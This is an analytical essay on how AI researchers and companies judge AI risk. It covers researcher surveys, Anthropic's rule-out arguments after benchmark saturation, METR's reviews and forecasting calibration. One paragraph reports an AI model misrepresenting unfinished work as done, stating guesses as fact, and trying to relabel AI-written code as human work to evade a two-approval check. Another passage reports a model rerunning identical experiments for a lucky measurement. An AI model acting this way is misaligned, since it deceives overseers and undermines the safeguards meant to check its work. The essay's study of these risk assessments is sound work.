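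One result resembles the toxicologist surveys. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But they were slightly more likely than university researchers to name job losses as their greatest worry (9% against 7%). None of them named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. As with the toxicologists, it is unclear whether the job changes people's views or attracts people who already hold them.

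### How the question shapes the answer

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their single biggest worry about AI, and only 3.4% named existential risk. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. Yet in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over the future.

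Both results can be true of the same people. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which she can already see happening. The free-text question measures what comes to mind first, not how likely people think a catastrophe is. Some other answers also overlapped with existential risk, with 4.0% of researchers writing about alignment and control and 1.0% about humans losing power. The answers predate the first reasoning models, so they may no longer describe what researchers think.

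The AI Impacts question has the opposite problem, because it prompts respondents to think about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who already fear catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who did take part, later regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction.

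Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That justifies asking the question, but not treating the 5% figure as a measure of danger. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully before answering, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their numbers. His criticism matters less for comparisons between respondents, because if the wording raises everyone's answers by about the same amount, it won't change who is more worried.

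People may also rate the risks low because they are unfamiliar with AI safety research, rather than because they like AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from the field. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off, but 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with the safety concepts.

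People who are less worried about AI might worry more if they knew the arguments. It's also possible that they haven't read the arguments because they already think the risk is negligible, just as most people reject astrology without studying its literature. And those who know the term "instrumental convergence" often learned it from people who were already worried. One small survey is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

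### Who answers, and who enters the field

Few of the people invited to these surveys replied. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 answers they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts received responses from 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 people it invited (14%). Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who ignored the AI Impacts invitation, suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard.

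Besides making the percentages uncertain, missing answers can create an apparent link between enthusiasm and worry where none exists. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 50 are enthusiastic about AI, 50 are worried about it, and the two attitudes are unrelated. Then 25 are both, 25 are only enthusiastic, 25 are only worried and 25 are neither. If the last 25 don't respond because the subject bores them, all of the unenthusiastic respondents will be worried, but only half of the enthusiastic ones will be. The survey would then seem to show that enthusiasm lowers perceived risk.

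Self-selection into the field can have the opposite effect. People who think AI is both useless and dangerous are unlikely to spend their careers building it. If the 25 who are only worried never become AI researchers, half of the enthusiasts in the field will be worried and none of the others. Enthusiasm would then seem to go with greater worry. This kind of selection could partly explain why many AI scientists see both high risks and high benefits, so their views don't refute the affect heuristic.

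Even a reliable link between enthusiasm and low risk estimates would not show which causes the other. A researcher's enthusiasm may lead her to see little danger, or she may be enthusiastic because she studied the danger and found it small, in which case her enthusiasm would not be evidence of bias. Her employer, peers or temperament could also produce both attitudes.

### An experiment that could separate cause from effect

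A better test would adapt Finucane's second experiment to AI researchers, drawing them from companies, universities and safety organisations. Participants would first state separately how much they like AI, how fast they expect progress to be, and how likely they think certain specific harms are by certain dates. The researchers would then assign them at random to read one of three true reports:

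- an AI success with no bearing on the danger, such as a tutoring program that helped children learn mathematics
- a newly saturated benchmark in an area like computer security
- an equally surprising discovery that has nothing to do with AI.

Afterwards everyone would answer the same questions again. A tutoring program is no evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so if reading about it lowered estimates of harm more than reading about the unrelated discovery did, that would support the affect heuristic. Responses to the saturated benchmark would show whether researchers find a success reassuring or alarming. A fourth group could read that a particular risk had turned out to be smaller than expected. If these participants came to like AI more, that would show enthusiasm can also follow from low risk estimates.

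The experiment would be feasible. Efendic and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 people in each of four groups, or 588 in total, for a 95% chance of detecting a fairly small change. If 4.3% of those invited gave usable answers, reaching that total would take about 14,000 invitations, far fewer than O'Donovan and colleagues sent. The main weakness is that one short text may hardly affect people who think about AI all day, so finding no effect would not prove that years of success have no effect.

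To test whether working at an AI company makes people see less danger, researchers could survey doctoral students in machine learning before they choose an employer and every year afterwards. If the future company employees already saw less danger as students, the difference between them and their classmates would come from who joins. If their views diverged only after they started work, the job would be the more likely cause. The Forecasting Research Institute could begin sooner because it already surveys the same people repeatedly. It could ask them again about major harm events and check whether the panellists who became more hopeful about AI also lowered their estimates of harm.

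## What do AI companies' risk assessments rest on when the tests are saturated?

AI companies ask their own employees how capable a model is, and use the answers to judge how dangerous it might be. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had passed most of the tests that could have shown it was unable to do an AI researcher's job. The company's main remaining evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

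### Why a passed test can't rule out danger

A rule-out works only while models fail the test. Suppose an assessor sees a 20% chance that a new model could replace a junior researcher. She sets it some research tasks that a model of that calibre would pass 95% of the time and a weaker one only 10% of the time. If the model fails, her odds fall from 0.25 to

0.25 × 0.05 / 0.90 ≈ 0.014

which is a probability of about 1.4%.

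Now suppose that models have become so good at short, tidy problems that even those unable to replace anyone pass the tasks 90% of the time. If the model passes, her odds become

0.25 × 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 0.26

or a probability of 21%, almost exactly where she started. She hasn't learned that the model is dangerous, but she needs some other reason to think it isn't.

In the *System Card* (2026) it published with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence. The company's policy at the time set a threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. One test for this was to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, but only 190-fold with the standard one.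 It also scored 0.612 on a wider set of research tasks, where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the threshold.

Even when a model fails a test, the result is reassuring only if the test is sound. Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.2 of 45 harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified, just below the 50% threshold Anthropic had set for a lower level of autonomy. One or two faulty tasks could explain that gap, and the benchmark has many. Anthropic later found a fault in one of its own tests, in which models try to make a small language model train faster. The runs had used whatever processor was free. On fixed hardware, Claude Opus 4.7's speed-up rose from 35-fold to 51-fold.

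### Sixteen employees

The survey asked 16 employees whether, within three months, better scaffolding and tools could turn Claude Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, and it published the result as 0 out of 16.

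Anthropic had a good reason to contact the five, because some of them had also said that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help, which is hard to reconcile with replacing a researcher. But some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, for instance by imagining a harder threshold than the real one. Anthropic did not contact them, so its recheck could lower the number of "yes" answers but not raise it.

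Even 16 sincere "no" answers would leave a lot of room for doubt. If a share p of similar staff would say "yes", the chance that none of 16 people picked at random would do so is (1 − p)¹⁶. Setting this chance at 5% gives the largest share that the survey could easily have missed:

(1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

So up to about 17% of similar staff might say "yes". In the original answers, 5 out of 16 (31%) said "yes", with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 59%. The follow-up conversations changed the result far more than a somewhat larger sample would have.

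A minority of 17% would not have put the model over the threshold, since Anthropic expected a model that crossed it to get many "yes" answers from most or all parts of the company. The answer options were a worse problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance had to give the same answer. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16.

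Anthropic called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. Wrongly ruling out the threshold would have had limited consequences, because for a model over it, the policy required security that Anthropic already had in place and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic decided to write a report of that kind anyway.

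### METR accepts the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used the survey to argue that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that argument, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material.

METR considered the lack of a "very unlikely" option a significant flaw and the small sample a minor one. It also thought the wording could have influenced people's answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the threshold had been reached. The key question was in a table about abilities that a junior researcher would have and "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured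 the five people it contacted, but METR had seen only summaries of those conversations.

One of the five never said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", which METR (2026) lists as a significant issue in its summary of the review. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The correct result was 15 "no" answers and one person who didn't answer directly, which raises the 17% limit to 18%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report and wrote a second version of its review to match the correction.

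A more serious objection is that AI could cause the feared acceleration without replacing researchers. METR gives the example of AI systems doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people only choose the research direction. Progress could then become much faster even if every employee truthfully said that the model couldn't do a researcher's whole job.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the Risk Report alone, but it also had its own tests of the model. By the time of the review, the public had also used Claude Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research.

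This outside evidence is convincing, because anyone who had automated a scientific field would probably have said so. But most of it did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Months of uneventful public use can help a company judge an old model, but that evidence isn't available when the company decides whether to release a new one. A model that never leaves the company has no public record at all, and Anthropic notes that its August 2026 Risk Report discusses two models that it has no plans to release.

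Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review but did not veto it or remove anything from the text. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

### Do people know how much AI helps them?

METR had another reason to distrust the survey from its own research on programmers. In early 2025, it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

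That slowdown no longer applies, because both the tools and the developers' experience with them have improved. The error of nearly 40 percentage points in the developers' estimates is more relevant here, because they were experts judging work they had just done, and they mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up, and by more than these estimates.

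The reason is that many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, for which METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI might halve the time for four of them. It would save her 20 hours out of 100, or 20%. If she kept three of those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers would measure a saving of 5 hours out of 70, or about 7%.

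Several participants also ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, so it was unclear how many hours they should record for each task. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR is now redesigning the study. This kind of trial gets harder to run as people find AI more useful, so researchers have to rely more on self-reports as the question becomes more important.

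METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ a lot. If a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the dashboard doesn't matter much to the project, the value of her work has hardly increased. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

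Respondents also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding that AI slowed its participants down. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the contrast is a reason for caution about the survey's other figures.

METR looked closely at the seven people who had given at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It found the claims of two others suspicious. A fifth seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in quantity rather than value. It had too little information about the remaining two.

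METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects that their estimates were more accurate because they knew how badly people had misjudged AI's effect in the first trial. But the same knowledge could have made them too sceptical, or their work may offer fewer chances to benefit from AI. These explanations are hard to tell apart without measuring how much AI actually helped them.

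### Biases that pull in opposite directions

In the Claude Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic's employees also estimated how much the model raised their productivity. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling of output. After the follow-up, nobody said that the model could soon replace a junior colleague, which is compatible with these estimates because a tool can double someone's output without being able to do the job alone.

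Survey answers can err in opposite directions. People who enjoy using AI may exaggerate how much it helps them, which makes rapid acceleration seem closer than it is. If the survey is presented as a way to rule out danger, the same people may underrate what the model can do, which makes it seem safer than it is. These errors affect different quantities and may differ in size, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

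METR's trial, which it cites against Anthropic's survey, is a good reason to distrust people's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's employees overrated or underrated the model. If people tend to overrate AI, an employee who says that a model can't replace a researcher is more believable. But the trial was about time saved on finished tasks, while Anthropic asked its staff to predict what a new model could do after three months of improvements to its tools. METR was especially sceptical of predictions of that kind, and someone who has hardly used the model could easily guess too low.

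### From surveys to daily experience

Anthropic soon stopped relying mainly on surveys, and it also changed its thresholds. Version 3 of its policy, adopted in February 2026, dropped the threshold about entry-level researchers. One of the thresholds that replaced it covers models that could sabotage sensitive systems they have access to. Anthropic accepts that several of its models meet this description, so it now argues that their behaviour and its safeguards keep the risk low, rather than trying to rule out the capability. The new threshold for automated research is much higher than the old one. A model must be able to replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of progress.

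Raising the threshold partly resembles NASA's redefinition of a failed engine part, since a higher threshold is easier to stay below. But Anthropic still requires itself to assess models that fall between the old and new thresholds, and NASA kept no similar requirement for its cracked blades. The new threshold is also closer to what people fear, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

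Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes a survey of 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic suspected these numbers would drop if it talked to the respondents, but this time it didn't. The combined share, five out of 18, is about the same as the five out of 16 in the earlier survey, although Anthropic called the new model's benchmark results a "striking leap". Surveys this small can hardly show whether opinion has changed from one model to the next.

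The main argument in April was that Anthropic's staff had used the model extensively and that it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. This was the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, based on talking to employees and watching them work. Anthropic conceded that it is hard to show outsiders what such a judgement is based on. It has made the same argument for later models, with different evidence:

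| Model | Old autonomy tests | Published support for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | mostly passed | survey of 16 employees |
| Claude Mythos Preview | all but one passed, not used as evidence | three examples of failures, survey of 18 employees |
| Claude Mythos 5 | all but one passed, not used as evidence | five examples, with the frequency of each kind of failure |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not run | summary of weaknesses, results on a new internal test |

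Claude Mythos Preview's failures were obvious. In one session, the user caught four factual errors in a tutorial it had written, and was still finding mistakes after twice asking it to check its facts. In another, it gave two contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's software worked before a single test settled the question. When asked to make a program run faster, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly with identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement.

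Examples like these show that a model makes mistakes that a good researcher wouldn't, but not how often. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic therefore drew its examples from 886 everyday uses of the model within the company. In 41 of these (4.6%), the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 it described work as finished or checked when it wasn't, and in nine it tried to get around a block instead of stopping. In one of those nine, code needed two human approvals because an AI had written it. The model tried to relabel the code as a person's work so that it would need only one, but a permission check stopped the attempt.

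If each use carries a 4.6% risk of an unverified guess, someone who uses the model 20 times has about a 60% chance of getting at least one. That fits Anthropic's judgement that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. But there was no comparable count for human researchers, who also make guesses and sometimes report work as finished too early. Anthropic used Claude to search the records for failures, so the search may have missed some that Claude can't recognise.

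A company can also use one such judgement to rule out a risk for several models. For Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic relied on its earlier conclusion about the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. It later described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in AI research and "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. Inferring a weaker model's limits from a stronger one's is sound, but if the company has misjudged its strongest model, it will repeat the mistake for the others.

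For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, that models can still fail. The model gets a copy of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Anthropic can therefore use a low score to rule out that ability again, at least until models saturate CoBench too.

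On CoBench, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff find Mythos somewhat more useful for this kind of work. CoBench also relies on a model to grade the answers. These problems don't matter much while scores are far from 85%, but they will once scores get close.

### Measuring the pace instead

The threshold for automated research also covers the pace of progress, so Anthropic can look for danger in the trend across models even when it can't find the limits of a single model. It adapted the method of Ho and colleagues, which combines many benchmarks into one ability score, and added a large number of internal tests. It fits one straight line to the scores of its earlier models and another to the scores of its later models, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

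For Claude Mythos Preview, this ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the lines. Progress had therefore roughly doubled at least, and the company had to explain why it did not think the model had crossed the threshold. It gave several reasons:

- The people responsible for the advances said in interviews that they had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it can say least about in public.
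- The trend reflects the work that went into building Claude Mythos Preview, not what the model will contribute to its successors.
- Employees' productivity gains were too small to double the pace of research.
- Early reports that the model had made major discoveries turned out to be exaggerated. In some cases it had reliably carried out a plan that a person had written.

The second reason is correct but not reassuring, because it means a model that starts a feedback loop will show up in the trend only after it has helped build the next model.

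The argument about productivity can be put into numbers. Employees estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic thinks the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the pace of progress. If progress grows as a power of productivity, that implies an exponent e of

40ᵉ = 2, so e ≈ 0.19

and the actual gain would speed up progress by a factor of

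4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

The exponent is low because research also depends on computing power, and because good ideas get harder to find. But if it were 0.5, a fourfold productivity gain would double the pace. The rule-out therefore depends on an exponent that is very hard to measure and on employees' estimates of their own productivity. Those estimates are probably too high, which would make the conclusion safer. METR suspects that people in such surveys count the time AI saved on tasks they would never have done without it.

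Two months later, Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 158.9 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic saw this as evidence against a feedback loop, because the new model was about as far above the old trend as its predecessor had been. But the scores are only 2.4 points apart, and their 95% intervals are about 8 and 7 points wide, so the data are compatible with faster progress, slower progress or no progress.

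The intervals are wide because most benchmarks are now too easy for these models, so saturation also weakens the trend measure meant to replace the saturated tests. METR had the same problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. It thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

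As of August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but it was less confident in that rating. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, its confidence had fallen because its most concrete tests were saturated and it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration. Anthropic removed many of the figures behind this judgement from the public version of the Risk Report because they were commercially sensitive.

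### How much research does AI lead?

In the autumn both Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI now does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Suppose that this work used to take up 26% of the staff's time and now takes none. The company could then do the same total amount of work

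1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast, which is well short of double. But the true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, and because the company can take on work that it previously had no time for. It could also be smaller, since people have to supervise the AI. Anthropic's own models rated who had led the work, and models tend to favour their own output, as Epoch AI found.

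OpenAI instead measures how often its agents succeed at research tasks. In October, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The company announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The success rate could understate progress if researchers give agents harder tasks over time, or overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail.

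Neither company's figure measures how much research has sped up. METR came closest to measuring this when it found that progress on well-defined tasks at Anthropic had doubled in speed within a year, probably mostly because of AI. That doesn't mean Anthropic's threshold has been met, because the threshold requires a doubling of overall progress, which includes deciding what to work on. But the gap between METR's finding and the threshold is not large. The share of work that Claude leads also grew more than 25-fold in six months, so a measurement from August is a poor guide to the following spring.

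### Acting without a rule-out

A company that can no longer rule out a danger can treat the model as dangerous. Anthropic does this for biological and chemical weapons. It cannot easily tell whether its models could significantly help someone with basic scientific training produce a known weapon, so it assumes that they could and applies the safeguards.

For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic came close to the same position with Claude Mythos 5. In one exercise, six biologists, each working with an expert in using the model, looked for ways to make a plant resistant to disease. Those without special knowledge of plant disease did better overall than the specialists. Graders estimated that the teams had produced 40 to 95 working days' worth of results in two days. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, mainly because it rarely produced new ideas and didn't challenge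 bad ones. But it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and it blocked general users from the model's advanced biology abilities anyway.

OpenAI took a similar approach to hacking when it tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability. For automated research, however, Anthropic still argues that its models are below the threshold. The difference may be partly practical, since a company loses little by stopping customers from asking about viruses but would give up much of the benefit of AI if it kept its own researchers from using it.

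Companies' assessments are hard to compare because each company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step towards a common standard. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study, which assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating outside their developers' control. METR noted that, apart from the exceptions it listed, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Using one reviewer for all four companies over the same period makes differences between them easier to see, but any blind spot in METR's review affects all four results.

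Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can request an external review of a Risk Report. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August edition, and complains that Anthropic accepts several objections to its reasoning without changing its conclusions.

METR did review one section of that report, on the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, reaches a verdict similar to the one on the staff survey. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but it found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples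 that Anthropic had left out of the public version left METR with the impression that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because it thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of their training or the company's safeguards. So even the judgement about the models' goals depends on the limits of their abilities, and METR had been unable to find those limits in Claude Mythos 5.

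## How can researchers' judgements be calibrated?

Assessors who can't find a model's limits have to rely on judgement. The best-tested way to improve judgement is to write forecasts as probabilities, score them once the outcomes are known, and show forecasters their scores. Most of the evidence comes from forecasts of political and economic events a few months ahead, so it applies more directly to predicting next year's benchmark scores than to predicting a catastrophe.

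### Scored forecasts, training and teams

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project, ran in the tournament. Over two years, participants gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise each forecast until the question closed.

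In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 people to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, some took a course in imagining scenarios, and others took neither. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the crowd's forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25 that shared information on a website. In the second year, the researchers put the best 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

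The table shows average Brier scores in the second year. Mellers and colleagues added up the errors on "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so a forecaster who always answers 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals with probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
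| Teams without training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams with probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork helped more than training. Superforecasters working in teams were about as accurate in a question's first week as people working alone were in its last week. But the researchers had picked the superforecasters for their skill, and they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. A company shouldn't expect the same improvement just from putting its staff into teams.

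Forecasters were well calibrated overall, but least so when they claimed certainty. When they said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to forecasters failing to update their predictions.

Training had a small but lasting effect. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6–11% in each of four years. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. The paper's review of earlier research suggests that teaching people a procedure works better than telling them about their biases, which is easy but has little effect.

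These results are now in dispute. Participants chose which questions to answer and when, so some may have looked skilled because they picked easy questions or waited for more information. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data to account for these choices and found that the benefits of teams and training shrank, mostly disappeared or reversed. Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing well is part of the skill. She proposes a new tournament, run jointly with the critics, in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

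The critics' version matters more for AI companies, because an assessor can't swap a hard question about a new model for an easier one or wait until the answer is obvious. The original team did compare forecasters with others on the same questions, and the benefits remained after it adjusted for when people first answered and how often they updated. Training is so cheap that it is probably worth doing anyway, but it isn't a reliable fix for a bad assessment.

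The Good Judgment Project also gained accuracy from the way it combined forecasts. Its best method weighted forecasters differently, discounted old forecasts and pushed the average away from 50%. The last step makes sense if people hold different pieces of evidence. When several of them independently arrive at 70%, someone who had all their evidence would be more confident than any of them. A common formula is

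p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average and a is above 1. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. If the forecasters have all seen the same evidence, this adjustment makes the combined forecast overconfident. It would be a bad way to combine the views of ten colleagues who have all been impressed by the same unreleased model.

Working in teams did not generally lead to groupthink. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, an analysis of the forecasting teams' conversations, found that teams did better if they cooperated more and reasoned explicitly in probabilities. But these volunteers saw their scores and had no product to release, so they had less reason to agree with one another than staff at an AI company do.

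### Reference classes and trend lines

The probability course taught forecasters to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. In September 2011, one question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the rate for such events in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals. One such miss is weak evidence against the method, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

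For a benchmark, the natural starting point is the trend in past scores. A forecaster can write down what the trend implies, then her own forecast and her reasons for departing from the trend, and later score both forecasts. If the trend is repeatedly more accurate, her adjustments are making her forecasts worse. The experts who forecast METR's time horizon in spring 2026 would have learned this quickly, because their median was below both of METR's trends.

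Trend projections also have problems, one of which is that they depend on the choice of test. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in June 2026 on questions generated from public data series, and in November 2026 overall. AI matched them on the data-series questions in May 2026. But in February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected from its own tests that AI would not overtake its professional forecasters until mid-2027, more than half a year after the Institute's overall date, although both projections were sensible and concerned much the same ability.

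Forecasters usually do best by taking the historical rate for a reference class of similar events and adjusting it slightly, but reference classes have worked worse for AI than for most subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. The usual method may do badly for AI because steady growth in computing power keeps producing things that have never happened before.

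Some experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted find the missed forecasts since 2022 less puzzling. Because AI abilities tend to rise together, the misses may amount to one large error, which wouldn't prove that the method is broken. On this view, forecasters should raise their estimates by less than the long list of failures suggests.

### Predictions before the test

People easily convince themselves that they expected a result all along, or that a threshold the model has just passed was never very meaningful. Writing predictions down beforehand makes both harder. Before a test, an assessor can record how likely the model is to pass, how likely she would then think it is to be dangerous, and what she would think if it failed. Her numbers have to satisfy

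P(danger) = P(pass) × P(danger if pass) + P(fail) × P(danger if fail)

Take the assessor from the previous section, who saw a 20% chance that a model could replace a junior researcher and set it tasks that almost any current model would pass. She should expect a pass with a probability of 91%, after which she would be at 21%. A failure would take her down to 11%:

0.91 × 21% + 0.09 × 11% ≈ 20%

The researcher can see before spending any money that the test probably won't change her judgement. The formula also implies that anyone who would feel safer if the model failed must feel at least slightly less safe if it passed.

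There seems to be no controlled trial of this practice among AI evaluators, so the case for it rests on logic and on the general results about scoring. The practice also needs questions that someone can settle, and saturation makes those scarce. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study of forecasts about AI speeding up its own development. No single benchmark could compare models of very different ability, so the researchers defined progress by what a hypothetical panel of experts would conclude about the models' economic value. This definition captures the right idea, but nobody can score the forecasts unless someone convenes the panel.

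### Betting inside the company

Internal prediction markets turn recorded forecasts into bets. Google's markets were biased towards optimism but still beat the company's own experts, and experienced traders reduced the bias over time. Secrecy need not prevent AI companies from doing the same. According to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, by 2010 IARPA had set up classified markets where intelligence employees with access to top-secret information could bet on future events.

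Prediction markets work only for questions that resolve reasonably soon. As Astral Codex Ten points out, few people will tie up their money for fifty years, and a bet on what would happen if a company made a certain decision has to be refunded if the company doesn't make it. Nobody could collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone. Employees may also be able to influence the events they bet on, for example by delaying a launch. A market could still give useful prices for questions like "Will our next model score at least 85% on CoBench by June?" or "Will METR find a significant flaw in our next Risk Report?"

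### Putting opponents to work together

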